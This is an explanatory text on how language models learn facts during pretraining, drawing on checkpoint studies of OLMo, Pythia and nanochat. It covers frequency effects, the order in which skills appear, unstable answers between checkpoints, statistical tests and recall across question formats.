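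This calculation is simplified, since a real model at this stage doesn't choose evenly among capitals. Its answers about other countries show what it has learned so far. If it also answers "London" for Peru and Japan, its answer probably doesn't depend on the country's name yet. If it answers "Lyon" for France and "Osaka" for Japan, it has connected each country with one of its cities and is only wrong about which one is the capital.

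A model's answers can go for a while without improving for two reasons. The probability of "Paris" may be rising but still below the scoring threshold, and the log-probability would show that rise. Or the model may be on a plateau like the one in the biographies, still learning to use the name, in which case the log-probability stays flat too.

Such a plateau is more likely early in training. When Chang, Park and colleagues inserted their passages, the probabilities rose after the first exposure, with no plateau. The model had already been trained on at least 170 billion tokens, so it had probably learned how to retrieve facts about a name. If a model's answer about one country isn't improving late in a run, the more likely reason is that the training data rarely mentions that country or that the model keeps forgetting what it has learned about it.

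### How far the results carry over to real training

A flat stretch doesn't guarantee later progress either. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as which of two countries is larger. They trained small models of 163 million parameters on web text mixed with invented examples of the task. When the examples made up 0.1% of the text, the models at first chose the country they had read about more often, then favored whichever country was in a certain position in the question, and finally learned to choose the right one. When the examples made up only 0.01%, the models never reached the last stage.

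The researchers then looked for the same stages in OLMo-2 models, which had trained on ordinary text. They used nine comparisons, each asked in two directions. The 32-billion-parameter model at first favored the more frequent name in 15 of the 18 cases, and the later stages mostly followed in the same order. When asked about the size of countries, it began to choose correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model did so after about 1 trillion. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept choosing by position until the end of training. The order of the stages in the small experiments therefore mostly held for much larger models, but the timing did not. Comparing two countries is also a different task from recalling one fact.

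Other results from the invented facts have held up in more realistic training. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) mixed 2,048 invented facts into web text and tested models on them with multiple-choice questions. Without any exposure, the models did no better than guessing. Their accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so early exposures helped far more than later ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk also tracked whole batches of ordinary training text and found the same jump right after the model trained on a batch, followed by forgetting.

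The plateau is the least certain part. In the biographies, all the facts have the same form and most people appear equally often, so the model learns the facts at about the same time and the average shows clear phases. In a real run, facts differ in how often they appear and how varied their wording is. Zucchet and colleagues expect similar plateaus for single tasks in natural text, but call this speculation. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing the training text about people, places and things, found no single period in which a model learned its real facts. The model learned some facts and forgot others throughout training, and learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps.

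Researchers can also change how often a real fact appears in the training text. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments that added or removed documents about a fact. Adding documents generally helped the model learn the fact and removing them generally hindered it, but the model failed to learn some facts despite the additional documents and learned others even after the researchers had removed the documents they could find. A developer who knows how often the training text states that Paris is the capital of France can therefore estimate when the model's answer will change to "Paris", but can't be certain.

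## Which facts and skills appear first in real training runs

Ordinary training text mentions some facts very often and others rarely, and a model has to learn grammar, arithmetic and translation from the same text. To see what models learn first, researchers have asked saved checkpoints of open models large sets of questions. Models learn facts and skills in a fairly regular order, and how often a fact appears in the text explains much of that order.

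### Grammar before facts

In an early study, *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained their own copy of RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks as BERT does. It had 125 million parameters and was trained on 205 gigabytes of text. They tested about 62 checkpoints on grammar, facts, common sense and reasoning. In one set of grammar tests, the model had to score a correct sentence higher than a faulty one, such as one with a plural subject and a singular verb. The factual questions came from LAMA.

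The researchers measured how much of the run the model needed to reach 97% of its best score on each test. It needed 36% of the run for choosing the grammatical sentence, and more than half for most tests of facts and common sense. The model learned very little reasoning. It did no better than guessing when comparing the sizes of two objects, and its best score on questions such as whether a chicken always or never has horns came before training began.

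The researchers also trained RoBERTa separately on Wikipedia, news and stories, using about 12 gigabytes of each. The model learned grammar first every time, but its learning of facts depended heavily on the text and was very slow with stories. Increasing the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes hardly improved the final scores, but adding news and stories improved them. Variety may therefore matter more than quantity, at least for a model of this size.

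These percentages show when the model stopped improving, not when it became good. A model that never learns most facts can still reach 97% of its low maximum score early in training.

### Places before people

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed 160 facts through the training of OLMo-7B, using 40 checkpoints from between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens, plus the finished model. The facts cover ten relations. Seven have mostly places as answers, but also languages and sports. These seven include 19 facts about capitals, with prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of". The other three relations have people as answers (the author of a book, the head of a company and the director of a film). The model got a fact right if it gave the highest probability to the first token of the correct answer.

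| | Places, languages and sports | People |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 113 | 47 |
| First checkpoint with 80% accuracy | 104 billion tokens | 293 billion tokens |
| Average appearances of each name in a large text collection | 92,154 | 2,001 |

The model often had the right person among its ten most probable tokens before it ranked that person first. For film directors, this took until about 209 billion tokens. For official languages, the right answer was in the top ten for every country at the first checkpoint and ranked first for every country at 83 billion tokens. But a model that only listed common languages would also have most of the right answers in its top ten.

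Hakimi and colleagues think the model takes longer to learn answers that are people because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so there are more names to choose from. Frequency may also matter, since by their counts the names in the first group appear 46 times as often. Countries and capitals average about 128,500 appearances each, while books and their authors average about 530. Both reasons probably play a part. Athletes and their sports appear only a quarter as often as countries and capitals, yet the model learned them quickly, perhaps because there are few sports to choose from.

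The researchers kept only facts for which the finished model gave the first token of the answer a probability above 75%. The curves therefore show when the model learned facts that it knew at the end of training. They can't show what share of all capitals it learned, or how many facts it learned and then permanently forgot.

### How parts of the network change roles

The same study looked at which parts of the network produced the answers. Each of OLMo-7B's 32 layers has one feed-forward part and an attention part made up of 32 separate units called heads. For each predicted token, the researchers worked backward through the network and kept only the parts whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then gave each head the broadest role that fitted its contributions:

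| Role | What the head contributes to | Heads at the start | Heads at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Tokens throughout the sentences | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-specific | Answers for one relation, such as capitals | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-specific | The answer to a single fact | 11 | 99 |

The number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Most of the early ones were general, and the specialized ones became active later. A few of the active heads contributed mainly to the names of subjects and answers.

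Fact-specific heads also changed roles more often than general heads. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head kept its role 95% of the time, while a fact-specific head kept its role only 48% of the time and became inactive 29% of the time. Of the heads that were fact-specific in the finished model or the last checkpoint before it, only about 20% were fact-specific in both.

The feed-forward parts were steadier, and most stayed general. Many became relation-specific between about 146 and 167 billion tokens, around the time accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this steadiness may come partly from their method. Each feed-forward part contains many neurons, so it is likely to contribute to almost everything, and the researchers also set a much higher threshold for it.

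Two checkpoints that both answer "Ottawa" may therefore use partly different attention heads to do so, and a developer who reads only the completions would not see the difference. It is uncertain how much the mechanism differs, because a head whose contribution is close to the threshold can change roles after a very small change in the parameters, and the researchers didn't switch off any heads to see whether the answer would change.

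### The order of 91 small tasks

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests whether different models acquire abilities in the same order. Its 91 tasks include 53 simple ones, such as copying a string of letters, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers recorded the first checkpoint at which each model got more than 80% of a task right.

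They then compared the resulting orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models acquire the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For this comparison they added a tenth model to the nine, and the correlation averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs. The lowest value, 0.64, was between the smallest model (410 million parameters) and the largest (13 billion). Amber and Crystal, which have 7 billion parameters each, had a correlation of 0.87, although one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on a mixture with much more program code.

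The models typically acquired the tasks in this order:

1. Copying
2. Simple operations on letters, finding a stated fact in a short passage, and working out whom a pronoun refers to
3. Simple logic
4. Simple world knowledge, which consists of capitals and currencies
5. Arithmetic in several steps and more complex reasoning

Capitals come late in this list, even though OLMo-7B learned facts about places early. The capitals task here covers 184 countries, many of which rarely appear in the training text, and a model must know at least 148 capitals to pass 80%. The OLMo-7B study tested only 19 capitals, all of which the finished model knew well. A model may therefore answer "Paris" for France long before it passes the capitals task.

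A task's position in one model's order is also uncertain if the task has few questions. Each of the three basic logic tasks has only 12. At a true accuracy of 80%, their typical sampling error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the capitals task. A high score by chance at one checkpoint can therefore make a logic task appear much earlier in the order.

Composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their component tasks, which was true in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite task emerged before one of its components, and in 3 cases before both. All three of those involved finding a first letter. Judging from the examples, this may be because the plain version of that task uses a whole sentence, while the composite versions use a single word, which may be easier.

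The models agreed much less when the researchers set the threshold relative to each model's best score. At 80% of that score, the average correlation between models was 0.50, and for one pair it was only 0.08. The researchers explain that a weak model can reach such a threshold without being any good at the task. For example, a model that never gets more than 10% of the capitals right passes the threshold at 8%.

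A fixed threshold has its own bias because it partly measures task difficulty. Easy tasks will pass 80% early in almost any model. Tasks that never reach 80% tie for last place, which also raises the correlation between models if they fail at the same tasks. The result is therefore good evidence about when abilities become usable, but weaker evidence that models learn in the same way. RoBERTa's percentages depend on its own best scores, which is a reason not to apply them to other models.

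The researchers found some of the same order inside the models. For each task, they averaged the model's internal state just before it gave a correct answer. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves, so the researchers could estimate a composite task's curve from those of the other tasks. The estimates accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model. Estimates based only on the simple tasks were less accurate. The method estimates a score at one checkpoint from other scores at the same checkpoint, so it could save a developer some testing, but it doesn't forecast what the model will learn next.

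### How far frequency predicts recall

Most of these studies can only suggest that frequent facts come first, because they didn't count how often each fact appeared in the training text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts, including 212 capitals, in 12 languages. For each fact, they also counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris", though some of these documents mention both without stating the fact.

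In English, the model answered about 80% of questions correctly after 209 billion tokens and barely improved over the next 1.5 trillion. After 41 billion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's frequency was still only weakly correlated with the chance of a correct answer. The correlation had risen to 0.95 by 125 billion tokens and was 0.93 at the end of the period studied.

The researchers also tested whether a fact's frequency can be used to predict whether the model knows it. For each language, they used a rule that predicts a right answer if the fact appears in at least a certain number of documents, and they chose the number that worked best. Their counts also allow a comparison with a rule that makes the same prediction for every fact. The figures below leave out facts whose names have the same spelling in another of the 12 languages.

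| Language | Facts the model knew | Best threshold (documents) | Correct predictions with the threshold | Correct predictions with one constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82% | 108 | 82% | 82% |
| French | 60% | 19 | 62% | 60% |
| Spanish | 53% | 5 | 59% | 53% |
| Russian | 31% | 201 | 70% | 69% |
| Chinese | 26% | 502 | 75% | 74% |
| Arabic | 18% | 3,485 | 83% | 82% |

The threshold hardly helps predict which facts the model will get right, except in Spanish. The high correlation is based on the share of right answers among facts of similar frequency, and individual facts vary a lot around these averages. In English, the model got 156 facts wrong even though they appeared often enough for the rule to predict success. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may still have seen those facts too rarely, or that the wording of the question caused the error. Only 18 of the 914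 facts in the English test appear in fewer than 108 documents, so the score of about 80% mostly reflects common facts.

*Counting short phrases as well as single words can predict more, at least in small models.* *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) bases its predictions on how often single words and two- and three-word sequences appear in the training text. For facts not used to fit the method, the predictions accounted for about 78% of the variation in how strongly Pythia models preferred the right answer over the course of training. The predicted step at which a model learned a fact was typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, so a model predicted to learn a fact at step 10,000 might well learn it at step 6,000 or step 18,000. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and larger models may depend less on short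 phrases.

Frequency is also related to how a model represents a fact. In some models, a single linear calculation turns the internal representations of countries into those of their capitals. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that these calculations work better for relations whose subjects and answers often appear together in the training text. This relationship held at every stage of training, so the amount of training alone doesn't explain it.

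### The same fact in other languages

OLMo-7B trained mostly on English text, and its progress in other languages depended heavily on their script. In Arabic, Japanese and Korean, its scores stopped improving within about 8 billion tokens, at a low level. In French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet, they kept rising. Greek scores also leveled off early, even though Greek is related to English and Turkish isn't. A shared alphabet therefore seems to help more than shared ancestry, probably because many names are spelled the same or similarly.

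When the model answered a factual question correctly in another language, it almost always answered it correctly in English too, but it often got a question right in English and wrong in another language. A developer who gets "Paris" from an English prompt can't assume that the same checkpoint would answer correctly in Arabic.

The model answered some questions correctly in languages in which the fact was rare. In Arabic, all but one of its 210 correct answers were about facts below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute most such answers to transfer from English. As evidence, they compared the model's internal states for the same question in both languages and found them more alike for rare facts the model knew than for those it didn't. This difference became clear after about 209 billion tokens.

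Transfer may not explain all of these answers, because many concern continents and religions, where a model can often be right just by giving a common answer, as BERT was on LAMA. Transfer is a more convincing explanation for answers about manufacturers, since Apple's name often stays in Latin letters even in Korean or Arabic text. The internal states for facts that the model never learned also became more like their English counterparts during training, but its answers didn't improve.

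### What an early or late answer tells a developer

When a model learns a fact early, the most likely reason is that the training text mentions it often. But the model may also answer correctly because the question has few plausible answers or because the right answer is a familiar name. In the comparisons by Chan and colleagues, the largest OLMo-2 model still mostly chose the more frequent name after 9 billion tokens, so it would have seemed to understand the question whenever that name was right. If a model correctly answers "Paris" early in training when asked for a country's capital, it still needs to be tested on the capitals of other countries.

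A late answer has more possible causes. The fact may be rare, such as who wrote most books, or there may be many plausible wrong names. The test may also be stricter than it looks, like the one that requires 148 capitals. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* found that when models learned facts tracked validation loss more closely than training step, so a developer comparing models of different sizes should again go by validation loss. If a model still can't name the capital of France at a loss where earlier models could, rarity is unlikely to be the reason, and the developer should check the prompt and the training data.

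The France question is of little use for rare facts. OLMo-7B reached 80% on places after 104 billion tokens, less than 4% of its 2.7 trillion training tokens. By then a model can probably answer a question about one of the best-known capitals, and that question can't show what it learns about other countries afterwards. A developer also can't use the date of the first correct answer to predict when the model will learn rarer facts, because it may never learn some of them. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes experiments that trained existing models further on documents with updated facts. Frequency was the best predictor of whether a model learned anything about a place or person, and for some of the rare ones, none of the models learned the facts.

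A more informative set of prompts would include capitals that appear in text with very different frequency, such as those of France, Slovakia and Tuvalu. It would cover several countries at each level of frequency so that one odd answer doesn't decide the result. The common capitals would show early in the run whether training is working, and the rarer ones could be used to measure progress later.

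## Why an answer can be right at one checkpoint and wrong at the next

Silberstein's model completed the weekday prompt correctly at step 62,000 and incorrectly after the last step. Chance can cause this change, for instance when two answers are almost equally probable. A model can also lose text it had memorized, and sometimes regain it without training on it again. It may also switch between two ways of answering. The two completions alone don't show which of these happened, but researchers can partly distinguish them by testing frequent checkpoints on many questions.

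### Sampling and near-ties

If a model samples its answers, the same checkpoint can be right once and wrong the next time. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) treats a single answer as one trial with a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The probability that an unchanged model gets one of two such trials right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for p = 0.5 and still 18% for p = 0.9. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for comparing test results, a model's scores on a whole benchmark can differ between two sampled runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

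The seven nanochat prompts avoid this problem because they run at temperature zero, but the model then always picks the most probable token, so a small change in probabilities can change the answer. Suppose the correct answer, "Sunday", has a probability of 0.31 and "Saturday" has 0.30, and at the next checkpoint the two are swapped. The completion goes from right to wrong, although the loss on "Sunday" has risen by only 0.03. This may be all that happened to Silberstein's weekday prompt, but nanochat doesn't print the probabilities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing next-token probabilities where possible, and advises against changing the temperature just to make scores less variable.

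Near-ties flip easily because every training step moves the parameters, even when the text is unrelated to the question. The learning rate controls how far they move. According to *Time to train! Base training*, the learning rate in Silberstein's run stayed constant until around step 57,300 and then fell gradually to zero. Smaller steps should make answers steadier, but the weekday answer still changed during this last stretch, and a near-tie can still end with the wrong answer ahead.

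### Testing a change in a score

With many questions, a developer can calculate how large a change chance would produce. In the same run, the score for matching brackets started at 0.09, rose to 0.17 and then fell to 0.10, all within the first 12,000 steps. With 500 questions, that is 45, 85 and 50 correct answers. If the first two scores came from independent sets of questions, the standard error of their difference, which is its typical size when only chance is at work, would be

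√(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 500 + 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.021

The rise of 0.08 is 3.8 standard errors, and chance produces a difference that extreme less than once in 6,000 comparisons. The fall of 0.07 is 3.3 standard errors.

Silberstein picked this task because its graph looked odd, and the more graphs there are, the more likely one is to look odd by chance. With 22 tasks each checked six times, there are 330 possible comparisons between two checks of the same task. Chance alone would make about 15 of these differ by more than two standard errors, but the probability that it would make any differ by 3.8 standard errors is at most about 5%. Silberstein was probably right that the rise was too big to be noise.

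A better test uses the fact that the questions were the same each time. nanochat's *base_eval.py* shuffles each task in a fixed way before taking the first 500 questions, and the program described in nanochat's *core eval* also keeps the solved examples the same. A paired test ignores questions with the same result at both checks. It counts the questions that changed from wrong to right, b, and from right to wrong, c:

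z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

The model went from 45 correct answers to 85, so b − c is 40. If it kept all 45 and added 40, z is 6.3. If it lost all 45 and got 85 others right, z is 3.5. The true value is between these, and probably not near 3.5, since easy questions tend to stay easy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which paired tests were several times more powerful than comparisons of averages. But nanochat writes only each task's average to its results file, so to run a paired test, a developer has to add code that saves the individual answers.

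Both calculations assume the questions are unrelated. Many SQuAD questions share a passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get several of them wrong. *evalci* reports that accounting for related answers can more than triple the standard error.

A single prompt is too little data for the paired test. If its answer changes from wrong to right, b is 1, c is 0 and z is only 1. Even if five of the six nanochat prompts with a right answer improved and none got worse, chance would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time.

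### Scores that keep moving

The bracket test shows that the two saved models probably differ, but not that the model learned something lasting and then lost it. Silberstein suggests that some text before step 10,000 helped the model with brackets and that later text pushed the parameters in another direction. Scores also rise and fall throughout training without any such event.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much benchmark scores vary between checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points. They also trained 20 models of this size, changing the starting parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot among the last checkpoints of a run also varied a lot between runs. A developer who trains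 only one model can therefore use its last checkpoints to estimate roughly how much a repeat run would differ.

Results on single questions fluctuate more than average scores. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and program code. Average scores rose over the long run, but the largest model's answers to many questions in a random sample kept alternating between right and wrong long after the early phase of training. Larger models were not consistently steadier.

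In the last fifth of that model's training, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for its multiple-choice score but only 0.6 for its average over all task types. Many answers can therefore change while the average stays steady.

### Text that disappears and comes back

A model can also give a wrong answer while still storing the right one. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied passages that Pythia-1B and Amber-7B had seen only once, early in training. They used training text that the developers had deduplicated, and they filtered out passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other text. They also left out repetitive passages, which are easy to memorize.

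At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model 32 tokens of a passage and had it generate the next 64, always choosing the most likely token. They counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its output into the original text. Most passages were never memorized. For those that were, the count went up and down, and the model sometimes reproduced a passage it seemed to have forgotten, without having seen it again. Across all the passages, the count fell about as often as it rose, and the counts didn't drift further apart over time.

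To test whether the missing passages were still in the model, Duan and colleagues chose some that needed more than 50 corrections at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They added a small random number to every parameter of the step-10,000 checkpoint, repeated this 200 times and kept the best continuation. This recovered many of the passages. It didn't work for passages the model never reproduced during this period or had not yet read, so the random changes were not creating the text. The recoverable passages also had a much lower loss than the others, so a developer could detect them without changing any parameters.

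Sampling 200 continuations at each of four temperatures failed to recover the passages. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sample must get all 64 tokens right. If each correct token has a probability of 0.9, only about one sample in 850 will be entirely right. A long greedy continuation is similarly fragile, because if the correct token narrowly loses to another early on, the tokens after it can be wrong too.

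The model may also have seen the content more than once. Two of the published examples are an automatic message from a chat channel and a website's disclaimer, and text like this tends to recur with small variations that the filter wouldn't catch. Duan and colleagues say their explanation of how the passages remain in the model needs further tests.

Some passages can return while most fade, so these results are consistent with the finding that gains from reading a fact fade on average. But they mean a developer can't conclude from one wrong completion that the model has lost a fact, or from a later right one that it has just read the fact again. The name of a capital is much shorter than 64 tokens, so it should depend less on a chain of near-ties between possible next tokens.

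### The same training with a different random start

Chance also affects which questions a model learns to answer. A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the training text. To measure the seed's effect, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each size. The original runs brought the total to ten per size.

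Models of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy, but they often chose different answers. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. It was about 0.5 between runs with different seeds from around step 10,000 until the end of training. If each question has four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs chose the same answer on about 63% of questions. Kappa was higher at step 1,000, about 0.7, possibly because all the models still relied mainly on word frequencies.

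The researchers also compared each checkpoint's answers with those of the finished model from the same run. Agreement rose to about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed there until step 10,000 and then increased for the rest of training. So the answers gradually stabilized within each run, but they differed between runs. The two 20-layer nanochat models fit this pattern, since they had similar scores but gave different wrong answers about the weekday.

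Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, had unusual accuracy, and their loss had jumped during training. In the smaller models, accuracy also fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so some answers that changed from right to wrong reflect a real decline. The evidence comes from small models, and larger ones may agree more on easy facts.

### When a shallow pattern competes with the real task

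Some questions have a tempting wrong answer, and here the changes can be far larger. Wen and colleagues used such questions to follow the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and two versions of Apertus, another open model, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published a first version in May 2026 and a revised paper in September. Most of the tests put solved examples before the question:

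| What the model sees | Answer from the shallow pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that label good reviews "Negative" and bad ones "Positive", then a good review | Positive | Negative |
| Several equations with the solution 83, then a different equation | 83 | 16 |
| Arithmetic problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Obviously true and false statements, then the claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
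| A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |

In a sixth test, the model reads roughly 100 ordinary facts about an unnamed historical figure and then answers further questions about that person.

The clearest case is an arithmetic test of 494 questions, each preceded by 32 solved examples. The larger Olmo 3 model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The sampling error at 81% is under two points, too small to explain the drop. At the middle checkpoint, the model probably continued the sequence of answers in the examples instead of doing the sums. It is unlikely to have forgotten simple arithmetic and relearned it within 40 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues call such switches in behavior mode-hopping.

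The results for historical figures call for more caution. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the model identified one of the figures about 90% of the time, but its score on the further questions varied between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. The test had only five questions per person. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each question, which measures the model's accuracy on those five precisely, but the score still moves by 20 points if the model switches between always right and always wrong on one question.

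### Checks against simpler explanations

Wen and colleagues tested whether scores vary a lot on every test. They ran the same models on ten ordinary sets of questions, covering the mood and topic of texts, math word problems and general knowledge, and the scores changed smoothly during training. The study therefore doesn't show that answers to simple factual questions change from one checkpoint to the next. A model that switches between counting upward and doing the sums may still name the capital of France at every checkpoint. But these scores are averages, so they don't show that every fact was stable. Nishida and colleagues found that individual answers changed while the averages stayed much steadier.

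The scoring rule doesn't explain the jumps either. In every test except the one about historical figures, the researchers compared the probabilities of answers they supplied, so a model couldn't fail by writing an answer in the wrong form. Near-ties between answers don't explain the jumps, because switching between two nearly tied answers would hardly change P(correct) − P(incorrect), which also jumped.

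The researchers tested whether single training steps were making the answers jump by training saved checkpoints for one more step on randomly chosen text. The probabilities hardly changed, even with a high learning rate. This rules out answers that flip from one step to the next, but answers could still change back and forth more slowly, because many steps separate two published checkpoints.

In another check, they averaged the parameters of five consecutive checkpoints. If each checkpoint were a noisy version of the same stable model, this should have removed most of the variation. It reduced the hopping in the arithmetic and other sequence tests but didn't eliminate it.

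When the researchers reworded two sets of film reviews, scores on the different wordings rose and fell together, which random noise would not produce. But scores on the two original sets had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on mood and topic tests were almost unrelated. So the models don't have checkpoints that are good or bad at everything.

### Does limited capacity explain the switches?

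Wen and colleagues suggest that a model has limited room for different ways of solving problems. Shallow methods learned early compete with more general ones, and recent training text influences which the model uses. The May version states that the text determines this, while the abstract of the September paper says only that it may.

The best evidence for the role of the text is an experiment with one Olmo 3 checkpoint and the arithmetic test. Wen and colleagues continued its training on three selections of the original data. With randomly chosen text, the model kept switching between the shallow pattern and doing the sums. With text chosen because it had favored the shallow pattern in the original run, the model stayed with the pattern, and with text chosen for the opposite effect, it kept doing the sums. The researchers describe the experiment as small and preliminary. The original run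 used randomly shuffled text, so each stretch of 20 billion tokens should have had nearly the same mixture. If the text caused the switching in that run, small differences in the mixture would need to have large effects, which is puzzling.

The evidence that limited capacity explains the switching is weaker. Larger models chose the correct answer more often after the same number of tokens, as the explanation predicts, but they also used more computation per token and had no advantage when computation was equal. The researchers didn't identify the competing methods inside the network or measure how much capacity each uses. There is good evidence that the models switch between ways of answering on these tests, but the reason they switch is still conjecture.

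The weekday prompt resembles these tests because "Saturday" naturally follows "Friday", but finding the correct answer requires counting. Silberstein's model may have switched methods, but a near-tie between "Saturday" and the correct answer would produce the same completions.

### Asking again at neighboring checkpoints

The emergence step, the first checkpoint at which an answer passes a threshold, is especially sensitive to all this. Suppose a model has not learned a fact but has a 20% chance of answering correctly at each checkpoint. If the checkpoints are independent, it will be right at least once in ten checkpoints with probability

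1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Requiring three right answers in a row lowers this to about 5%. Answers at real checkpoints aren't independent, so the exact figures will differ, but a developer should use a run of right answers, rather than the first one, to estimate when the model learned a fact.

Combining neighboring checkpoints also makes scores steadier. Nishida and colleagues found this both when they averaged the parameters of up to 20 checkpoints and when they combined the checkpoints' multiple-choice answers by vote. In *MaP*, averaging four checkpoints made later checkpoints score higher than earlier ones more consistently on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On RACE, a reading test, the later checkpoint had the higher score in about 62% of pairs before averaging and 87% afterwards. The averaged model is used only for testing, and training continues from the latest checkpoint. Averaging can hide a real, short-lived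 change, so the developer should also keep each checkpoint's own score.

The prompt, solved examples, temperature and scoring rule have to stay the same across checkpoints. Wen and colleagues' tests are another reason to choose the examples carefully. If a developer puts three questions with the answer "Paris" before a question about Italy, the model may answer wrongly only because it copied the pattern. Using several sets of examples, with the same sets at every checkpoint, reduces this risk.

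The number of questions needed depends on the size of the change that matters. Near 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs about 800 questions before a five-point change reaches two standard errors, and a paired one usually needs fewer. With only a handful of fixed prompts, it is most useful to also record the log-probabilities of the right answer and its main rival at several checkpoints before and after a change. Small movements around a tie suggest that the answer changed by chance, while a large gap that reverses at several checkpoints makes a change in how the model answers more likely.

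## Whether a fact learned in one form of question is available in another

A checkpoint that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may still pick the wrong city in a multiple-choice question. This couldn't happen in an ordinary database, because every query about the capital of France reads the same entry. To test whether language models work the same way, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed facts through training in six question formats in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. About half the time, a fact that the model could already recall in one format was not yet available in another.

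### 230 facts in six formats

The facts cover five relations, with 46 facts for each: the capitals of countries, their official languages, the countries where landmarks are, the cities where companies are based, and the instruments that musicians play. The researchers wrote ten phrasings of every kind of question. They moved the right answer through all the positions in multiple choice and used both a true and a false statement in the true-or-false format, so that a model that always chose the first option or always answered "True" would gain no advantage.

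They put these questions to 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. A hundred came from the main part of training, about 14,000 steps apart, and the other five came from later stages, including three from after the model was trained as an assistant. They counted a fact as available in a format once the first token of the right answer had an average probability above 0.6, after correcting for guessing. They counted the model as able to handle a format once at least a quarter of the facts were available in it.

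| Format | Prompt about France | Model can handle it from | Facts available on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | "The capital city of France is" | Step 70,000 | 32% |
| Filling a blank | "The capital city of France is ___." | Step 70,000 | 47% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | Step 85,000 | 50% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four cities | Step 99,000 | 72% |
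| Negative multiple choice | "What is NOT the capital city of France?" with two cities | Step 868,000 | 42% |
| True or false | "The capital city of France is Paris." | End of base training | 65% |

### The prediction and how often it failed

If all formats draw on the same stored fact, the model needs only two things to answer in a given format. It has to know the fact, which it can show in any other format, and it has to be able to handle the format. For a fact f and a format t, this gives the prediction

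E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

where E(f, t) is the emergence step of the fact in that format, E(f, other formats) is the first checkpoint at which the fact is available in any other format, and E(t) is the first checkpoint at which the model can handle format t.

Suppose the model can complete the sentence about France at step 70,000 and can handle multiple choice from step 99,000. It should then choose Paris by step 99,000. If it first chooses Paris at step 140,000, the prediction fails. The last column of the table gives the share of facts for which the prediction held.

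Of the 1,380 combinations of a fact and a format, Elhelo and colleagues left out 174 in which the fact appeared in that format first, because the prediction doesn't apply to them. They also left out 175 failures in which the model had meanwhile lost either the fact in the other formats or the ability to handle the format, which favors the prediction. The prediction still failed in 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 cases. In a repeat with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, it failed in 50.3% of 1,074 cases.

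The result also holds at thresholds other than 0.6. At 0.4, the failure rate was 50.9% for the smaller model and 44.7% for the larger one, and at 0.8 it was 49.2% and 33.5%. The strictest threshold left only about two thirds as many cases to test.

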